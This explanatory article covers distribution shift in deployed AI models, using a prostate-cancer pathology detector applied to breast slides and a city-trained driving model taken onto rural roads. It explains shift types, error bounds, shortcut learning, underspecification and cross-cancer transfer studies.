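# Distribution shift across domains in deployed AI: from prostate to breast cancer, and from city streets to rural roads

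## What are distribution shift and intended use?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The training data comes from the source setting, and people use the model in the target setting. Training adjusts a model until its answers fit the source data, which doesn't guarantee good answers on other kinds of data. Intended use is the purpose, users, inputs and conditions for which a developer offers a system. A hospital or vehicle operator can compare its plans with the intended use before collecting any data, whereas finding a distribution shift usually takes measurement.

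A hospital that has a program for finding prostate cancer in scanned biopsy slides might start running it on breast biopsies. An operator might send a driving model trained on city streets out on rural roads. Programs that detect prostate cancer are already on the market. The FDA (2025), which regulates medical devices in the United States, cleared one called Galen Second Read as equivalent to an earlier one, Paige Prostate.

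On breast tissue, the detector would have to distinguish malignant growth from the many benign breast conditions that can resemble it. Its scores for malignant and benign tissue would also have to fall on the correct sides of a cutoff chosen for prostate slides. The driving model would have to find the edge of a rural road with no kerb and perhaps no painted line, take bends at higher speed, and respond properly to a tractor or a deer. Some of what each model learned should carry over, since cancer cells in both organs often have enlarged, dark nuclei and a car ahead looks much the same anywhere, but experiments are needed to determine how much.

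### Why a good test score may not carry over

Developers usually divide their labelled data into three sets, as *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes. They use a training set to fit the model's parameters, a validation set to monitor progress during training, and a hold-out test set to measure performance after training. All three sets come from the development data. Deployment data are the data the model receives later, in the clinic or on the road.

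A hold-out score estimates how well the model will perform on new cases from the source setting. A larger hold-out set makes that estimate more precise, but every added case comes from the same hospitals or streets, so the extra precision doesn't help predict performance at a different hospital or on a different road. The estimate can be too optimistic even for the source setting. Castro and colleagues note that teams reuse their development data over many rounds of work, which leaks information about the test set into the model's design.

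A fall in accuracy after deployment may go unnoticed because deployment data, unlike test data, do not come with correct answers. If the detector fails to flag a breast slide that contains cancer, the hospital learns of the mistake only when someone diagnoses the cancer another way.

### The types of shift

Suppose x is an input, such as a slide image or a camera frame, and y is the correct answer, such as "cancer" or a steering angle. Each setting has a joint distribution, which gives the probability of each pairing of input and answer. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) uses P for the source distribution and Q for the target distribution. In this notation, distribution shift means that P(x, y) ≠ Q(x, y).

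The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways, and *Adaptive Domain Generalization for Digital Pathology Images* (2023) derives the standard types of shift from them:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

P(x) is how often each input occurs, P(y) is how often each answer is the right one, P(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the input, and P(x | y) is how often each input occurs among cases with a given answer. If all of these could change without limit, a model trained on the source could perform arbitrarily badly in the target, and training on the source would be pointless. Covariate shift and label shift each assume that one factor stays the same.

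In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct answer for a given input does not (P(x) ≠ Q(x), while P(y | x) = Q(y | x)). In medicine, the common cause is a difference in equipment. For example, a different scanner renders the same biopsy in slightly different colours, but the diagnosis is the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a starker example, in which a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs has to classify cartoons of them.

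In *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, Sikar and Garcez (2024) deliberately created a covariate shift. They trained networks to steer in a driving simulator, then brightened the recorded frames by adding the same amount to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. Brightening a picture of a bend does not change the correct steering angle. Yet the network they plotted could barely follow the correct angle with 80 added, and with 120 added it was clearly no longer steering. They call this a toy experiment, but it shows how a model can fail even when the task stays the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) warns that the fitted prediction rule may need adapting even when P(y | x) is stable. Some research also uses the term "covariate shift" more loosely, without requiring that P(y | x) stay fixed.

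**Label shift** changes how often each answer occurs but not what the inputs for each answer look like, so P(y) ≠ Q(y) while P(x | y) = Q(x | y). Medical test sets often contain a much higher proportion of disease than clinical practice does. According to Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, a summary of regulatory data, the clinical study of that detector used 171 cancer slides and 356 benign ones, so about a third were cancer. A laboratory that finds cancer on one slide in twenty has a label shift relative to that study, even with the same scanner and organ. On the road, "pedestrian" is the right answer much less often outside town for a model that classifies objects in front of the car, though pedestrians look the same in both places. If the deployer knows the new frequencies, they can correct for the shift by weighting each training example by Q(y)/P(y), as Castro and colleagues describe, so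 that answers more common in the target count for more.

**Concept shift** changes the correct answer for the same input, so P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x). According to the FDA's summary of the Galen studies, the reference pathologists counted a slide as positive if it showed cancer or atypical small acinar proliferation, a suspicious finding that falls short of a firm diagnosis. A laboratory that reserved "positive" for confirmed cancer would label some of the same slides negative. Traffic rules can also cause concept shift. New York City forbids a right turn on red unless a sign permits it, while the rest of New York State permits the turn unless a sign forbids it, so two identical frames of a junction without a sign require different behaviour.

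Reweighting does not help here. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy without explicit assumptions about how the labelling changed, and they expect that part of the data may need relabelling. The problem can also arise within a single institution. *Machine Learning Techniques for MRI Data Processing at Expanding Scale* (2024) reports that one expert's annotations can drift over time.

Moving from prostate to breast cancer does not fit neatly under any of these headings. The label is still "cancer", but the cancerous tissue looks different, so P(x | y) changes. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) lists this separately as conditional shift. The frequency of cancer and the staining may also change. Real deployments tend to mix types of shift in this way, and the names are most useful for working out which corrections might work.

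### Inputs and classes missing from the source

The formulas above compare frequencies, but a harder problem arises when the target contains inputs or classes that the source lacks, as it sometimes does. Breast biopsies show kinds of tumour that do not arise in the prostate. A rural road may have a cattle grid or a ford, and a city dataset may have no example of either. Reweighting cannot fix this because the source has no such examples to weight more heavily. Castro and colleagues state that there is no guarantee about performance for variation absent from the training data.

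A classifier with two possible outputs will produce one of them even for an image it was not designed to handle. Some developers therefore place a filter in front of the model. *Analysis of Invasive Breast Cancer in Mammograms* (Adhikari, Joshi and Baral, 2025) describes one for a detector that works on breast X-rays. The filter reduces each image to numerical features, compares them with those of stored mammograms, and rejects the image if its similarity to the nearest ones is below 0.85. The paper reports that the filter rejected every image in its out-of-domain test sets. This result is encouraging for filtering out CT and MRI scans, which look very different from mammograms. Breast and prostate biopsies are harder to tell apart, because both can arrive as pink and purple sections under the same stain.

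### Measuring the errors

Any claim that a model loses accuracy in a new setting rests on counts of right and wrong answers. The second Galen study provides such counts. Twelve pathologists read 772 slides, about half of them positive, then looked again at whatever the software had flagged. The table gives their final readings, so it describes pathologists working with the device, not the device alone. The two error counts were calculated by subtraction from the totals the FDA reports.

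| Final reading | Slide truly positive | Slide truly negative |
|---|---:|---:|
| Positive | 1,115 (true positives) | 136 (false positives) |
| Negative | 72 (false negatives) | 991 (true negatives) |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a detector flags, here 1,115 of 1,187, or 93.9%. Specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged, here 991 of 1,127, or 87.9%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 1,115 of 1,251, or 89.1%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity), here 0.91.

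Label shift affects some of these measures more than others. Suppose a laboratory has the same sensitivity and specificity, but only 5% of its slides are positive. Of 2,000 slides, 100 are positive and readers catch 94 of them. The other 1,900 produce about 229 false alarms. PPV drops to 29% and F1 to 0.44, although the readers distinguish positive from negative slides as well as before. A PPV or F1 score reported without the frequency of disease is therefore hard to apply elsewhere.

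Most detectors produce a score and raise a flag when it exceeds a cutoff, called the decision threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also causes more false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A detector can keep a high AUC in a new setting and still do badly there. If every score falls by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but some true cases drop below the unchanged threshold and are missed. Galen uses a threshold fixed in advance.

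Specificity also depends on whether it is counted per slide or per patient. In a separate study of 347 patients whose biopsies pathologists had first called benign, the device by itself reached a specificity of 91.6% per slide and 46.9% per patient. The per-patient figure is lower because a patient usually has several slides, and one false flag makes the whole case a false positive.

### Stating where a system should work

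A medical device has a statement of intended use, in which the developer says where the system should work. The statements for Galen and Paige Prostate cover prostate needle biopsies and don't mention breast tissue. Galen's is limited to core needle biopsies in one standard preparation, digitised on one model of scanner, from patients whose biopsies a pathologist has already called benign. The software flags slides for a second look, and the laboratory may not use its output alone to diagnose or rule out cancer. Paige Prostate's statement is similar but allows use after the first review of any prostate needle biopsy, whatever the result.

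On slides that the study pathologists had initially called benign, their sensitivity with Galen's help was 36.3%, or 41 of the 113 positives they had missed. The 93.9% in the table is higher because it includes all the cancers they had found unaided. Both figures are correct, but the lower one describes the use for which the company offers the product. NIST, the US standards institute, adopts a definition of validation as objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a *specific* intended use. By that definition, good results on prostate slides do not validate a breast detector.

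Vehicle engineers call the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work its operational design domain (ODD). The engineering body SAE's standard definition, reproduced in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), covers environment, geography, time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists urban streets and rural roads as separate road types, so an ODD may include one but not the other. A United Nations forum approved the first global rules for automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, says manufacturers would have to describe the ODD in detail,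 including road type, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.

An ODD focuses more on the surroundings, and an intended use more on the purpose and the user. They also differ in what happens when a system is used outside them. The California DMV's regulations, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, provide for the user to take over the driving when a vehicle leaves its ODD, or for the user or the system to bring the vehicle to a stable stop. Galen's summary describes two automatic checks before the software scores a slide, one for the amount of tissue and one for blur. A sharp breast slide with plenty of tissue could presumably pass both.

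Two parties are responsible for these boundaries. The developer builds and supplies the system and writes the intended use or the ODD. The deployer uses the system and knows which slides or roads it will be used on. For Galen, the developer is Ibex Medical Analytics and the deployer is the hospital or laboratory. California's rules similarly distinguish the manufacturer from the end user, meaning a vehicle's registered owner or lessee other than the manufacturer. They also count anyone who installs autonomous technology in an existing vehicle as a manufacturer. A company that runs its own driverless taxis is both developer and deployer. The hospital with the breast slides is only a deployer, and it may know very little about the data used to train the model.

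## Why does a model that works in one setting fail in another?

A hospital that wants to run a prostate detector on breast slides usually has one number to start from, the detector's error rate on prostate slides. Learning theory limits how much higher the error rate on breast slides can be. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved this bound for models that choose between two answers, such as "cancer" and "benign":

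target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

### The error bound

The source error is the share of prostate slides the detector gets wrong. The divergence measures how differently a class of models, such as every model that one network design can produce, behaves on the two sets of slides. The rate at which two models in the class disagree can differ between prostate and breast slides, and half the divergence is the largest such difference for any pair. If two versions of the detector disagree on 2% of prostate slides and 40% of breast slides, half the divergence is at least 0.38. Counting disagreements doesn't require diagnoses, so a hospital can estimate the divergence from unlabelled slides.

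λ is the smallest sum of errors on prostate and breast slides that any single model in the class can achieve. It is small if one visual rule finds cancer in both organs. It is large if tissue that signals cancer in the prostate is normal in the breast, because any single rule then misclassifies that tissue in one of the organs. Concept shift also raises λ, because if two laboratories label the same slide differently, every model is wrong about that slide by at least one laboratory's labels.

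The proof compares the detector with that best joint model. The detector's error on breast slides is at most the joint model's error there plus the two models' disagreement rate. Their disagreement rate on breast slides is at most their disagreement rate on prostate slides plus half the divergence. On prostate slides, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their errors on those slides. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

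The bound rarely yields a useful number in practice. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating λ usually requires some labelled target data. A hospital with diagnosed breast slides could instead measure the detector's error on them directly. The divergence can also be too large to be useful, because a flexible class of models probably contains a pair that agree on nearly every prostate slide and disagree on nearly every breast slide. Half the divergence is then close to 1, and the bound allows the detector to be wrong on every breast slide.

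Estimating the divergence from a sample adds a further allowance to the bound:

4 √[(2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′]

Here m′ is the number of unlabelled slides from each setting, d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class is, and 1 − δ is the desired confidence. The simplest useful class is a single cutoff on a score, for which d = 1. Even for this class, the allowance is 0.55 with 1,000 slides from each setting and 95% confidence. Large networks have far higher VC dimensions, which increase the allowance.

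The bound is also only an upper limit, so a model can do better in the target than in the source. In *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift*, Lu, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) trained a skin-disease classifier on one photographic atlas and tested it on another. Its accuracy was 37% on the first atlas and 51% on the second. A large divergence is therefore a reason to test the model, but it doesn't show that the model will fail.

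### A worked example with a fixed threshold

Suppose a detector's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 for benign slides and mean 3 for cancer slides, both with standard deviation 1. It flags any slide that scores above 1.5. That threshold lies 1.5 standard deviations from each mean, so sensitivity and specificity are both 93.3%. The difference between a random cancer score and a random benign score has mean 3 and variance 2, so the AUC is 0.983.

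The table shows this detector under three changes. In the first, the share of slides with cancer drops from 40% to 5%. In the second, cancer stays at 5% and a new stain or scanner raises every score by 1. In the third, a scanner lowers every score by 1 instead.

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% cancer, original scores | 93.3% | 93.3% | 90% | 0.983 |
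| 5% cancer, original scores | 93.3% | 93.3% | 42% | 0.983 |
| 5% cancer, scores raised by 1 | 99.4% | 69.1% | 14% | 0.983 |
| 5% cancer, scores lowered by 1 | 69.1% | 99.4% | 85% | 0.983 |

Label shift alone causes the drop in PPV from 90% to 42%. Among 1,000 slides, 5% of which contain cancer, the detector catches 47 of the 50 cancers and raises about 63 false alarms. On the scanner that raises scores, false alarms increase to about 293, and pathologists would probably notice the extra work. The scanner that lowers scores is more dangerous because the detector appears to have improved. False alarms fall to about 6 and PPV doubles, but the detector misses 15 cancers instead of 3.

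Moving the threshold to 2.5 for the first scanner, or to 0.5 for the second, would restore the original performance. But the hospital would have to know which way the scores had moved, and it couldn't learn this from the AUC, which is the same in every row.

In this example, the bound can be compared with the actual error. Assuming that the class is all possible cutoffs on the score, that cancer stays at 5% in both settings, and that the allowance for sampling is left out, the source error is 6.7%, half the divergence is 0.36 and λ is 0.05. The bound therefore permits a target error of up to 48%. The actual error is 29% with scores raised by 1 and 2% with scores lowered by 1. The bound is the same in both cases because the two scanners move the scores equally far. The 2% is misleading because it is lower than the source error even though the detector misses five times as many cancers, which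 have little effect on overall error when cancer is rare.

### Shortcut learning

In the worked example, the scanner changes every score by the same amount. In practice, the effect of a change depends on which image features the model learned to use. Training rewards any feature that helps predict the answer in the source data, whether or not it is related to the disease. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the correct answer in the source setting for reasons that may not hold elsewhere.

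In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict cancer from mammograms after erasing all the breast tissue. They left only the view markers, small labels in many mammograms that give the side of the body and the angle of the view. On American test images, the model reached an AUC of 0.691 (95% confidence interval 0.644 to 0.736).

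The markers helped predict cancer in the St. Louis hospital's images because of how those images were assembled. In the training set, 2.6% of images without markers showed cancer, compared with 1.2% of images with them, so images without markers were about twice as likely to show cancer. In the British images, the rates were much closer, at 17.7% without markers and 20.4% with them, and the same model's AUC was only 0.542, barely better than chance. The experiment shows that markers carry enough information that a detector could rely on them, though not that a normal detector would do so when the breast is also visible. Tsue and colleagues removed the markers from the images used by their actual detector.

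That detector also used the country an exam came from as a shortcut. Its AUC was 0.945 on the combined test set, but only 0.838 on the American exams and 0.892 on the British ones. Cancer was present in 31.4% of the British test exams and 0.9% of the American ones, and the detector generally gave British exams higher scores, with or without cancer. By the test-set counts, about 77% of the comparisons behind the combined AUC are between a British exam with cancer and an American exam without it, so the detector could get many of them right by recognising the country.

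A separate model could distinguish the American mammograms from the British ones with an AUC of 0.954. When training drew equal numbers of cancers and non-cancers from each country, the detector's AUC rose to 0.861 on the American exams and 0.918 on the British ones, but its AUC on the combined exams fell to 0.920. A buyer comparing only the combined figures would therefore have chosen the detector that performed worse in both countries.

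Doctors can unknowingly give a model a shortcut. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-lesion model that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. That ink is missing when a model is used before any doctor has looked at the skin. Similarly, a prostate cancer detector could learn to associate cancer with the staining of a hospital that receives many advanced cases, and a driving model trained in cities could learn to steer by the kerb, which many rural roads lack.

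*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) measured how a shortcut affects accuracy in text classification, using a cue about an actor that was correlated with the label. A model with standard training scored 87.0% when the cue agreed with the correct label and 57.4% when it contradicted the label. A second model, trained with invariant risk minimization, scored 72.6% and 67.1%. This method looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same across several sets of training data. The second model depended much less on the cue, but was also less accurate on clean text, at 71.6% against 75.9%. Averaged equally over the three conditions, the standard model was more accurate, at 73.4% against 70.4%. Which model is better in a new setting depends on how often the cue is misleading there, which a deployer may not know.

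### Underspecification

When a shortcut improves the source score, the source data conflict with the intended use. This conflict cannot be the only cause of failure, because D'Amour and colleagues showed that models trained in the same way on the same data often fail in different ways. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out source data but have learned different things. Similarly, an algebra problem with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions, with nothing in the problem to favour one of them.

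The random seed determines the random numbers from which a model's training starts. Researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the seed used in the last stage of training. The training photographs came from four types of camera. On photographs from a fifth type, the models' AUCs varied more than on the standard test set. The new-camera set was small, with 287 images against 3,712, but the difference in variation was statistically significant even after allowing for its size (p = 0.007). For two of the models, the researchers also compared the predicted probabilities of disease with how often disease was actually present. The two models gave nearly the same results on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different results on the fifth. Testing only on the familiar cameras would have given little sign of this difference.

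The effect can be much larger. The same paper reports on 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The drop in the average reflects a weakness all the copies share, while the wider spread comes from underspecification.

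The evidence on patient groups is less certain. Ten skin-disease models, again differing only in the random start of their last training stage, varied in accuracy from one skin type to another. Chance could explain the variation for most skin types, but the variation looked more systematic for one of the darker types, which had 798 images (p = 0.03). D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory, which seems right because they tested several groups.

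*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested many models on Camelyon17, a collection of small tissue images from breast-cancer patients. The task is to tell whether an image contains tumour. Models that were 95% accurate at the hospitals that supplied their training images ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Data augmentation, which artificially varies the training images, reduced this range but did not eliminate it.

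Underspecification also makes it harder to say which of two products is better. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) points out that if two versions of the same medical-imaging model, trained with different random seeds, can differ significantly, a significant difference between two different models may mean little. The paper adds the variation between seeds to an existing calculation of how often claims of superiority are false, and describes this work as preliminary. Similarly, if a developer retrains a detector, a hospital's earlier tests on breast slides may no longer apply, even if the detector's prostate scores stay the same.

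### Does source accuracy predict target accuracy?

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's source accuracy against its target accuracy. For many pairs of datasets, though not for Camelyon17, the points fell close to a straight line, a pattern now known as accuracy on the line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and tested on a reproduction of it, the line explained 99.7% of the variation. For 162 models that classified satellite images from later years than their training images, it explained 98.4%.

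The relation between source and target accuracy is a straight line only after a probit transform, which converts each accuracy into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. An accuracy of 93.3% becomes 1.5, and 97.7% becomes 2. The line usually lies below the diagonal, where the two accuracies would be equal, so every model loses accuracy in the target, but by a predictable amount. Models that are more accurate in the source are then also more accurate in the target.

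Miller and colleagues derived such a line from a simple mathematical model with two classes of bell-shaped data. The shift multiplies the distance between the class means by α and the spread within each class by γ, then moves the means in a random direction. For a linear classifier in many dimensions,

probit(target accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(source accuracy)

With α/γ = 0.7, for example, source accuracies of 93.3% and 97.7% fall to about 85% and 92%. The random movement has little effect, because in a high-dimensional space a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction a given classifier uses.

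The last assumption is the weakest. If the shift affects the features a model relies on, its direction is no longer random with respect to that model. Suppose stain colour gives the right answer on 95% of source slides and 50% of target slides, while the shape of the nuclei gives it on 85% of both. A developer who compares source scores will choose a model that uses stain colour. The more a model depends on stain colour, the higher its source accuracy and the lower its target accuracy, so the line relating the two slopes downward.

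In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found downward slopes on Camelyon17 itself. They took ten networks already trained on its images and retrained only the last layer of each, for between one and ten passes through the data. With more passes, source accuracy tended to rise slightly while accuracy at the new hospital fell. They explain convincingly why others had missed this. When they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the models with ten passes, the slope disappeared and left a vertical band, which is what an earlier large study had reported.

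The changes in source accuracy were small, though, and the slope became obvious only after Teney and colleagues added models trained to rely on different features. They also found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets. Developers normally keep the version of a model with the best source score, so on such data they discard the versions that would do best in the target.

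Labelling errors can also cause a negative correlation between models' accuracy in the original setting and their accuracy in a new one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data can be enough to do this when combined with many features irrelevant to the task. They proved a lower limit on linear classifiers' error in the new setting under these conditions and observed the effect on real datasets. Pathology has some of both problems, since experts disagree about borderline slides and images contain much that is unrelated to cancer.

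Source and target accuracy can also be positively correlated overall but negatively correlated on a subset of the target cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to decide whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, then tested them on X-rays from another hospital system. Across all 71,433 target images, source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. The team then used an algorithm to search for images on which models with higher source accuracy did worse, and found a set of 55,000 with a correlation of −0.60. They found similar sets in Camelyon17, with 35,000 of 129,838 images at one hospital and 60,000 of 146,722 at another.

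Searching for a negative correlation makes finding one more likely, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation on another. The correlation stayed positive on randomly chosen images and almost disappeared on the images that models most often got wrong, so the negative sets are not just collections of hard cases. Among drawings and paintings of objects, the search found a set containing only about 6% of the images. The result is still limited, because no hospital receives exactly the images an algorithm selected. It matters most where the selected images have something medical in common. In the X-ray set, diseases of the lining of the lung were overrepresented, and a clinic that specialises in them could be better off with a model that ranks lower overall.

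*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, by Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), argues that the upward line between accuracy in the original setting and accuracy in a new one appears because popular test collections leave out the harmful changes in shortcuts. If so, the line reflects how researchers chose their datasets more than what happens when a product moves to a new hospital. The high correlations are still real for the shifts that Miller and colleagues measured, and a hospital replacing one scanner with a similar one may well face a shift of that kind. A move from prostate to breast cancer is much less like those shifts.

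Even if accuracy in the new setting follows a perfect line when plotted against accuracy in the original one, the hospital can't predict a model's accuracy on its own slides unless someone has already measured that line for the same change in setting. Lu and colleagues trained a model to rate breast density on mammograms from one type of scanner, where its accuracy was 70%. On three other types its accuracy was 68%, 58% and 51%. No one could have predicted from the 70% alone which scanner would reduce accuracy the most.

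## Does a prostate-cancer detector find breast cancer?

A model trained on prostate slides can probably tell most breast tumours from normal breast tissue, but it outlines the tumours much less accurately than a model trained on breast slides. The published tests also leave out most of the cases that make breast diagnosis difficult. The main evidence comes from three studies that trained models on one kind of cancer and ran them on others. All three took their slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of tumour samples from many hospitals. None tested a commercial detector such as Galen or Paige Prostate.

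### Telling tumour from normal tissue

In *Deep learning-based cross-classifications reveal conserved spatial behaviors within tumor histological images* (2020), Noorbakhsh, Farahmand and colleagues built a separate classifier for each of 19 cancers. They cut every slide into square patches 512 pixels wide. They used a network pretrained on everyday photographs to turn each patch into numerical features, and trained only the last layers, which classified the patch as tumour or normal. Each slide's score was the share of its patches classified as tumour. On new slides of the same cancer, the AUC averaged 0.995.

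The team then ran each classifier on the other 18 cancers, which gave 342 pairings. The average AUC fell to 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.11. The AUC was above 0.8 in 300 pairings, but the lower end of its confidence interval was above 0.8 in only 164. Breast cancer was one of the easiest targets, with an average AUC of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.04.

Breast slides seem to be easy for almost any tumour classifier. For every pair of classifiers, Noorbakhsh and colleagues listed the three tissues on which the two agreed best, patch by patch. Breast appeared on these lists 132 times, compared with 27 expected by chance. A good score on breast therefore doesn't show that breast cancer especially resembles prostate cancer. The 0.97 AUC is an average over classifiers trained on many organs, so the figure for a prostate classifier could be lower. AUC also doesn't show whether a cutoff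 chosen on prostate slides would work on breast slides.

In *Exploring Histological Similarities Across Cancers From a Deep Learning Perspective*, Menon, Singh and colleagues (2022) trained 11 models on cancers of seven organs, using 9,792 slides in all, and scored individual patches instead of whole slides. Outside its own organ, the prostate model had its highest F1 score, 0.942, on breast cancer. Its lowest was 0.563, on chromophobe kidney cancer, an uncommon tumour, where its AUC of 0.548 was little better than guessing.

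The prostate model's highest AUC on any other cancer was 0.945, on liver, so its AUC on breast cannot have been higher. Judged by each model's best result on another cancer, it was the least transferable of the 11, since each of the other ten reached at least 0.95 on some cancer it had not trained on. Five of those ten did so on a second cancer of the same organ, an advantage the prostate model lacked, but the breast, liver and stomach models reached 0.98 without it.

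### Checking the F1 score

The F1 score of 0.942 on breast is less impressive than it looks if most of the patches are labelled cancer. Suppose a program calls every patch cancer. It misses nothing, so its sensitivity is 1, and its PPV equals p, the share of patches that really are cancer. Its F1 score is then

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

If 90% of the patches are cancer, a program that labels every patch as cancer gets an F1 score of 0.947 without using the images. It matches the prostate model's 0.942 when about 89% of the patches are cancer. Such a mix is plausible because TCGA holds roughly nine breast tumour samples for every normal one, though patches need not follow the same ratio, since one slide can supply many more patches than another. Still, the F1 score alone can't show that the prostate model recognises breast cancer.

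Accuracy has the same weakness. Menon and colleagues treat an accuracy above 0.9 as a sign that two cancers look alike, but a program that always answers "cancer" would be right 90% of the time on a set that is 90% cancer. The AUC is safer here because that program would score only 0.5. The high AUCs that Noorbakhsh and colleagues measured are therefore better evidence that tumour classifiers carry over to breast cancer.

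Both studies also used imprecise labels. TCGA records whether a slide contains tumour but not where the tumour is, so both teams gave every patch the label of its slide. A patch of fat or healthy gland from a cancer slide counted as cancer in both training and testing.

These labels can give a good detector a low score. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patches come from cancer slides and 100 from normal ones, but only 60% of the patches from cancer slides contain tumour. A perfect detector flags only those 540 patches. Scored against the slide labels, it appears to miss 360 cancer patches, so its sensitivity is 60% and its F1 score is 0.75. The program that calls every patch cancer still has an F1 score of 0.947.

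With labels of this kind, a classifier can also learn shortcuts, such as a difference in staining or preparation between cancer slides and normal ones. Noorbakhsh and colleagues have some evidence that shortcuts don't fully explain their results. The correlation between two classifiers' patch scores averaged 0.45 over all slides, and it barely changed on tumour slides alone, where no difference between tumour and normal slides could help. So the classifiers have learned something in common about where in a slide the tumour is, though a correlation of 0.45 means their scores still differ a lot.

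### Outlining tumours in 21 cancers

*Comprehensive evaluation of cross cancer generalization in histopathology segmentation models* (Bedau, Harder and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and most recent of the three studies. It tested segmentation models, which assign every pixel of an image to a type of tissue, such as tumour or stroma, the supporting tissue around it. The team already had five such models, for breast, colon, lung, kidney and prostate, and ran all five without retraining on 7,706 slides from 21 cancers.

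A pathologist in training, supervised by a senior colleague, scored how well each model outlined the tumour and its stroma. The scale ran from 0 to 10, where 10 meant ideal, 8 excellent, 6 good, 4 poor and 2 very poor. The table gives the average scores on breast and prostate tumours and across all 21 cancers.

| Model trained on | Breast tumours | Prostate tumours | All 21 cancers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
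| Breast | 9.1 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Lung | 7.5 | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| Colon | 6.6 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Prostate | 5.8 | 7.8 | 4.8 |
| Kidney | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

The prostate model scored an average of 5.8 on breast cancer, just short of "good" and 3.3 points below the breast model's score on the same slides. The standard deviation was 1.8, so a slide one standard deviation below the average would score 4, or "poor". Still, among the 20 cancers from other organs, the prostate model scored higher only on ovarian, bile duct and thyroid cancer.

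The breast model did far better in the opposite direction. It scored 8.2 on prostate tumours, slightly above the prostate model's 7.8, even though the prostate model had trained on some of the archive's prostate slides. The error bound from learning theory cannot explain this asymmetry, because for a given class of models both the divergence and λ are the same in either direction. The training data seems to matter more here than how different the two organs are.

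The likely reason is that breast cancer takes more forms than prostate cancer. About 95% of prostate cancers are acinar adenocarcinomas, which consist of abnormal glands, and the prostate model learned mainly to recognise those. For the breast model, a pathologist chose 274 slides to cover several growth patterns, including tumours that form glands and tumours that spread as single cells. The prostate model also has only 5 tissue classes, while the others have 10 to 13. Bedau and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons between their models because the detail of the training annotations also varied, so the study can't separate the effect of the organ from that of the annotations.

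The scores seem fairly consistent. A senior pathologist independently scored 598 of the outputs, and the intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect) was 0.87. It was lower within the outputs of a single model, ranging from 0.64 to 0.82. The scores are therefore more reliable for comparing models than for comparing slides.

The team also checked the scores against the Dice coefficient, which measures how far a model's outline overlaps with an expert's:

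Dice = 2|X ∩ Y| / (|X| + |Y|)

X is the area the model marked and Y the area the expert marked, so a perfect match gives 1 and no overlap gives 0. For this check, the team counted both the prostate model's "benign gland" class and its tumour class as tumour. A cancerous gland that the model had called benign therefore got full credit if the outline was right. This is a reasonable way to test outlines, but it doesn't show that the model can tell a malignant gland from a benign one.

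### Where the studies disagree

The prostate models did poorly on kidney cancer in both studies that reported results for it. The one in the segmentation study scored 3.0 on chromophobe kidney cancer, consistent with the near-random AUC that Menon and colleagues found. The breast models' results were less consistent. The 2022 study's model had its lowest F1 score, 0.66, on chromophobe kidney cancer, while the 2026 study's model scored 7.6, close to "excellent". The two teams trained different networks for different tasks, so a result for one breast model may not hold for another.

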